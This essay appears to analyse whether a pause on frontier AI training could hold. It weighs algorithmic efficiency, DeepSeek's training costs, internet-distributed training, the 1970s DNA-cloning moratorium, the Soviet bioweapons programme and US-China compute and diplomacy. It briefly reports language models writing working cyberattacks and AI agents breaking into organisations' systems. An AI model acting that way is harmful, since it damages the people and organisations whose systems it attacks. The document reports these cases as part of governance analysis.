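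Larger developers may also get more out of the same published ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most made little difference. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a modest level of accuracy, it needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design, the LSTM. To reach a higher level, which took a larger model, it needed one twenty-ninth. If this trend holds at larger scales, a decade of progress cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,400 for a model the size of 2023's large models, but perhaps only 20 for a very small one.

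On this account, big spenders gained most of the benefit, which would help keep the number of frontier developers low. But Epoch AI warns that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from tiny experiments. They also did not test better data or distillation, which help small developers most. New designs may well favour the leaders even as these other methods help smaller developers catch up.

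Discovering an improvement takes more compute than using one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues also expect some valuable ideas to look useless until somebody tries them in a large run. The developer with 600 chips in the bottom row of the first table could follow a known recipe but would have struggled to find it. A pause on only the final training runs would not affect most of the efficiency gains that let newcomers in. Extending the pause to large experiments would probably slow those gains.

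Running a model can also take a large cluster. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the main stage of training would have, but required much more computing for each answer. A newcomer might therefore be able to train a strong reasoning model but not run it on a large scale. That limit offers little protection where one success is enough to do harm. Scher mentions a paper in which researchers used language models to write working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

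### What DeepSeek's figure left out

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and reports spread that it had cost under $6 million. Many people concluded that frontier AI no longer needed great wealth, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

The figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about two months, or 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The number is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, or about 2.3 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example.

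But according to the report, the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the price of the cluster, since DeepSeek had calculated the cost of its chips as if it rented them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. So the $5.6 million was roughly what a company that already had DeepSeek's staff, data and methods would spend to repeat the run.

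V3 was still cheap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had used over ten times as much compute. Some of that difference is due to Meta, since Llama 3.1 has a reputation for making up for inefficient methods with more compute. Amodei argued at the time that V3's cost was in line with the existing trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes his 2025 guess that the trend was about fourfold a year. He ran a competitor and wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but later evidence mostly supports him. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, which specialised in small models, got about 60 times as much.

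For anyone designing a pause, the size of a training run matters more than its cost. V3 used a third of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, on a cluster far too small to stand out among the world's data centres. A pause that applied only above that threshold would have allowed DeepSeek to train V3 and then R1.

### Training over the internet

A developer might also train a model across several sites instead of in one large cluster. The main obstacle is that chips exchange corrections to the model at every training step, often every few seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites share and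 average their changes. Later projects also compress the changes.

So far these methods have worked only for fairly small runs. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated a run across three continents that trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. One of the largest runs since then produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that appeared in March 2026. Its participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

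If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then after just under four years a run of Covenant's size could reproduce a model like Grok-3. If it falls 16-fold a year, that would take two and a half years. Training runs over the internet will probably grow in the meantime, which would shorten both times.

Volunteers would be very hard to include in a pause. There could be thousands of them, they may not know one another, and others could replace any who agreed to stop. But they recruit in public and publish their results, so nobody would be surprised by what they had done. They also need more than home computers, because each site must hold a working copy of the model.

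A company or government that secretly linked several ordinary data centres would be a greater danger to an agreement. In 2023 Google trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data centre, using its own fast connections. With methods like DiLoCo, the connections could be slower and the sites smaller and further apart. Inspectors who looked only for very large power users would miss these sites, so they would have to track the chips instead.

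### How cloning spread after 1975

DNA cloning also quickly became easier. Cohen recalls that other researchers set out to repeat and extend the experiments almost as soon as the first papers appeared. In 1973 a biologist had to purify EcoRI or know someone who would send some. By 1975 a new company, New England Biolabs, was selling such enzymes from a catalogue, and in 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual, *Molecular Cloning*, that newcomers could follow step by step. Berg later said the method had soon come within reach of high-school classes.

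Biology had an access effect but hardly any performance effect, because a bigger budget would not have made the deferred experiments much more powerful. The pause therefore needed every newcomer to cooperate. Newcomers to AI usually arrive at a level the leaders have already passed, so an agreement not to advance the frontier can leave them out. The leaders have this advantage over the biologists only while they are ahead in compute, and a pause uses up that lead.

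The biologists first held back because their colleagues asked them to. As their numbers grew, the 1976 guidelines made restraint a condition of NIH grants. Grace notes that people outside the NIH's reach followed the same rules voluntarily. In December 1978 the NIH issued looser guidelines, and over the next few years it exempted most routine cloning. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

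The NIH could relax the rules because the evidence was reassuring. Altered bacteria tended to be feeble, and scientists learned that genes often move between species in nature. So fewer experiments seemed to need restricting, even as more people became able to clone DNA. Eleven scientists had asked their colleagues in 1974 to promise to hold off on certain experiments, but thousands of laboratories never had to keep such a promise about work that had proved dangerous.

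Cheaper training might not come with similar good news. If the compute needed to train models like those that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 falls sixfold a year, hundreds of companies will be able to afford a training run by the end of the decade that only five can afford now. Restraint would then have to become stricter as the number of developers grew, and it would need something like the NIH's rules, but binding on people who never depended on NIH money.

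## Countries outside the agreement: the Soviet Union then, China now

Most biologists outside the United States did not depend on NIH money. A few European laboratories received NIH grants, including François Jacob and Jacques Monod's at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, but for the rest the Berg letter was only a request from foreigners. Several Western European governments and funders acted on it within weeks. The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar while it secretly built a weapons programme around the same techniques.

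### How far the pause reached

French biologists had less choice about the moratorium than the Americans who proposed it. Fredrickson writes in a note that the French government's research agency soon set up two committees, one on ethics and one on safety. When the agency reviewed grants in the summer of 1974, it imposed a moratorium along American lines. In Britain the Medical Research Council, a public funder, asked its scientists to observe the pause, and a working party under the botanist Eric Ashby considered what should come next. The working party concluded in January 1975 that the research was valuable enough to continue with precautions. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, sat on both Ashby's working party and the committee that organised Asilomar.

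The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) also backed the Berg letter and offered to help run the conference, which more than twenty of its members attended. Its chairman, Niels Jerne, was less convinced. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) recounts that Jerne told a magazine in August 1974 that his own laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into bacteria would be "entirely harmless." Jerne joined the organising committee but took no part in its work, and a colleague remembered him saying that the whole thing was wrong. He missed the conference, apparently because of illness.

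Fredrickson's list of participants names 53 foreign guests from 15 countries, though he gives the number as 60 in his text. Britain sent ten, besides Brenner, and Switzerland and France sent six each. Others came from Japan, Australia, Canada, Israel and Poland. The National Academy of Sciences' programme lists only American and British speakers. It includes the coordination of different nations' policies as part of one evening talk by an American lawyer.

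The countries represented at Asilomar were home to nearly everyone who could clone DNA at the time. Nobody came from China, where the Cultural Revolution had severely disrupted the universities. So the pause needed agreement only from the United States, a few European countries and perhaps the Soviet Union.

### The Soviet weapons programme

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorsteinson argues that a voluntary AI moratorium would probably fail. One of his reasons is that the biologists' pause worked in the West but did not stop DNA-splicing research in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. The dates partly support him, but they also show that the programme was not a response to the pause.

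*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to start the program between 1969 and 1971, before anyone had cloned DNA.

| Date | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1971 | President Nixon ends the American biological weapons programme | Soviet leaders decide to build weapons using the new genetics, and issue a top-secret decree in 1971 |
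| April 1972 | The Soviet Union signs the Biological Weapons Convention | Weapons work continues |
| 1973 | Cohen and Boyer publish their cloning method | A further decree assigns work to civilian institutes |
| April 1974 | Berg's committee meets on 17 April | An order of 24 April creates Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for weapons research |
| February–March 1975 | The Asilomar conference takes place, and the Convention comes into force a month later | A programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, codenamed Ferment, is already under way |

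The programme's main advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. He knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. For decades the state had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and it had banned genetics from teaching and research until 1964. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only the military would fund the work needed to catch up. People credit him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would give money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov did the most to win support for the programme.

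The Soviet program had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). *Nuclear blindness* puts the cost of Biopreparat alone at 1.5 billion roubles or more over its first 15 years. Soviet scientists inserted genes into plague bacteria to make them resistant to common antibiotics. Spreading antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked it was one of the things the Berg letter had asked everyone to put off.

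It is much less clear whether Soviet scientists did any of the deferred experiments during the seven-month moratorium. Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, let alone how to apply genetic engineering. The programme plainly ignored the pause, but it may not yet have been able to do the deferred experiments. The official documents remain secret, and outsiders rely largely on defectors, memoirs and interviews.

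Soviet scientists knew about the Western work from journals and meetings. Alexander Bayev, who spoke for the Soviet delegation at Asilomar, later recalled that a 1969 paper by the American geneticist Jonathan Beckwith had caught his attention before the work of Berg, Cohen and Boyer appeared. At the end of the conference he said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Two of the other four delegates came from the institute that Ovchinnikov directed. A later director named it as one of the main institutes carrying out the secret decrees, but that doesn't show that any of the five delegates knew what the programme was for. In 1978 Fredrickson, by then head of the NIH, visited Bayev in Moscow and gave him the proposed revisions of the American safety guidelines.

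### What each side believed about the other

American biologists thought they had no military rival. Jacobsen (2026) reports in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War* that David Baltimore, who opened the Asilomar conference, later said he and his colleagues had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone was keeping to the treaty against biological weapons. But in his opening remarks, Baltimore had called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and then said the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One of the conference's working groups wanted the final statement to call for a treaty banning genetically altered organisms for military use. According to Cobb, the organisers left this out, and Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available.

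Soviet weapons scientists believed that the United States was still developing biological weapons, because the KGB had told them so in briefings and said their country had to do the same. Historians disagree about where this idea came from. American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a hidden programme, and the former analyst Raymond Garthoff noted that Soviet work intensified soon afterwards. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, which draws on interviews with former Soviet officials, concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to pursue such weapons. Whatever the source of the idea, the Soviet Union was racing against an American programme that had ended, while the United States did not know the Soviet programme existed.

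If the biologists had known about the secret Soviet work, the pause might still have held among university scientists. They competed to publish first, and a secret laboratory that published nothing could not beat them. The US government's response is harder to predict. It could have asked military laboratories to do the deferred experiments, although Nixon had just abandoned biological weapons, partly because the armed forces saw little use for them. The Soviets were also too far behind to take the lead in seven months. The biologists' ignorance therefore helped, but it probably mattered less than the fact that no participant would have lost anything to the Soviet Union by waiting.

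Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. A voluntary agreement among scientists provided no way to detect such a programme, and neither did the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors.

The companies developing AI cannot be similarly unaware of their foreign competitors. China's leading developers publish their models, and American executives often bring up China when someone proposes slowing down.

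### What China can do alone

The Chinese companies closest to the frontier include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. Their best published models trail the best American ones by about three to ten months, depending on who measures and how. The gap in computing power is much wider. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Pilz and other researchers found about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and about 15% in China, though they estimated that their sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total. ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the Financial Times. Projections at the time for the four largest American spenders combined started at $600 billion.

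Some of what these companies use comes from China and some does not.

| Input | From China | From abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | More than twice as much generation as the United States | Very little |
| AI chips | Huawei's Ascend chips, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make | Nvidia chips that companies bought legally, smuggled in or rented in other countries |
| Lithography | A prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not made working chips by late 2025 | Older ASML machines, since the Dutch government has not let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet ones |
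| Fast memory | Early efforts by the memory maker CXMT | Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled before American restrictions in December 2024 |
| Training methods | Original research and reinforcement learning | Published Western research, and answers copied from American models |

China can already train large models without American chips. In 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. Training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the standard formula, just over the European Union's threshold and about a fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

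The supply of such chips is small by world standards. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each does about 80% as many operations per second as an H100, 200,000 of them would provide about 1% of the computing power Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, which would provide about 3% of that total.

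But 3% of the world's computing power is still enough for a very large run. Training a model slightly larger than Grok-3, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 190,000 of these chips a little over three months if they worked as efficiently as Nvidia's. That many chips is under a third of the planned output for 2026. They may not work that efficiently, though. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia's for training. A company that put so many chips into one run would also have fewer for experiments and customers.

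If American companies paused, China could probably catch up with them even without foreign chips, though it would take longer than with them. Overtaking the American companies if they kept going would be much harder. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. He said the Americans could devote huge amounts of computing to research, while companies like his used most of theirs to serve customers.

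### What the export controls have done

The American controls began in October 2022, and the government has changed them repeatedly. The first version restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. Nvidia sold the H800 legally for about a year, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 the government stopped using link speed as a criterion and set limits mainly on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

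The US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed sales again that July. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which matches the H100's raw speed and has more memory, if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. By then China was discouraging its companies from relying on Nvidia, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were not letting the H200 into the country.

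Nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips, so it is difficult to measure how much all this has slowed them. Several have said the shortage hurts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But smuggling has weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which the rules mostly allowed, though by October 2026 they were losing some of that access.

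The controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked better than those on chips. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print each fine pattern in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving much faster. But estimates of Huawei's production vary widely and depend heavily on how much fast memory it can get.

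The chip controls have widened the gap in computing power much more than the gap between released models, which is still only months. Better algorithms, distillation and published methods have partly made up for the missing chips. The computing gap would matter more during a pause, because it would determine how quickly Chinese companies could move beyond the frontier once they had caught up.

### Mistral, the Gulf and others

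Developers in other countries are easier to bring into an agreement. Mistral, the leading French AI company, relies on Nvidia chips, and its largest shareholder since 2025 has been ASML, which already follows Dutch and American export rules. The large data centres planned in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need American licences for their chips. If the United States wanted a pause, it could make restraint a condition of supplying chips, as Cohen did with his plasmid. These developers could still hire staff from companies that stopped, and a Gulf government with money and chips already in place could be slow to cooperate. But none of them is likely to overtake the leading American companies within a few months.

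### Whether a pause hands China the lead

President Trump's position comes closest to ruling out any pause. He has said the priority in AI is to beat China, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he does not want to share the American lead. The argument is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, the lead of a few months disappears, customers and armed forces turn to Chinese models, and the United States has nothing to bargain with.

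The objection that China would catch up is strong against a pause of a year or more but weak against one of six weeks. It also depends on counting the American leads in models and chips as one. A pause in training would use up the lead in models, but American companies could keep building data centres during it and resume with more computing power. The objection is more persuasive if AI will soon take over the work of improving itself, since a company outside the agreement that reached that point first might never lose its lead.

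Amodei draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying chips and chipmaking machines to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He wants them to use it to slow development rather than stop it. His September plan also begins with strict export controls, which would protect the democracies' lead until their governments negotiate with authoritarian ones.

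The size of the buffer depends on China's share of computing power. Suppose Chinese developers had a fifth of the computing power that the leaders used for their last models, roughly the ratio in Pilz's survey. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, they would need about 11 months to match those models. If it falls threefold a year they would need 18 months, and if it falls 16-fold, only seven. Each further halving of China's computing power would add between three and eight months, depending on the rate. Export controls could therefore allow a pause of some months, though hardly one of several years.

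The calculation probably overstates the buffer. Chinese developers are only months behind despite having far less computing power, partly because they can learn from American models. A pause would also have to end before they caught up, whether or not the companies had finished the safety work it was for. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers he wants to restrict, which gives other people a reason to check his figures.

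### What two governments could agree

A third view is that the US and Chinese governments could reach an agreement that dozens of laboratories cannot, because there would be only two parties and each could compel its own companies to comply. Since 2023, China has required developers to register public generative AI services with the authorities, so it has more control over those developers than the NIH had over most foreign biologists.

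Such an agreement would depend on whether other countries could detect violations, as two treaties that the Soviet Union signed in 1972 show. It broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale because weapons laboratories looked like civilian ones and nobody could inspect them. It largely kept to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences that satellites could see. American satellites found a large radar in Siberia that breached the treaty in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. Big training clusters are about as easy to find as that radar, but satellites can't show what the chips are doing. Smaller clusters and better algorithms are harder to detect, as the weapons laboratories were.

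Some Chinese scientists have supported international limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in calling for red lines that would, for example, forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval. Xi Jinping also told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency systems. But that summer Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A pause that left the United States ahead and kept the chip controls in place would look much like that to the Chinese government.

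The two governments have begun to talk about AI. Officials met once in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol would limit who gets the technology but leave both countries free to develop it.

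When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides formally announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue and says "in November 2026." Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

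Neither text mentions slowing development. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, what kind of incident would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a China specialist whom VOA interviewed, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. McGuire told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

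Even this much could help with a later pause. Companies that have to report incidents to their government are easier to monitor, and officials who have handled a few incidents together would know whom to call about a suspicious training run. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests leaving disputes over chip exports to separate meetings, which might ease tensions and could work for sharing incident reports. But chips would be hard to leave out of talks on a pause, because the two sides would have to count each other's chips, and China would be unlikely to allow that without asking for more of them.
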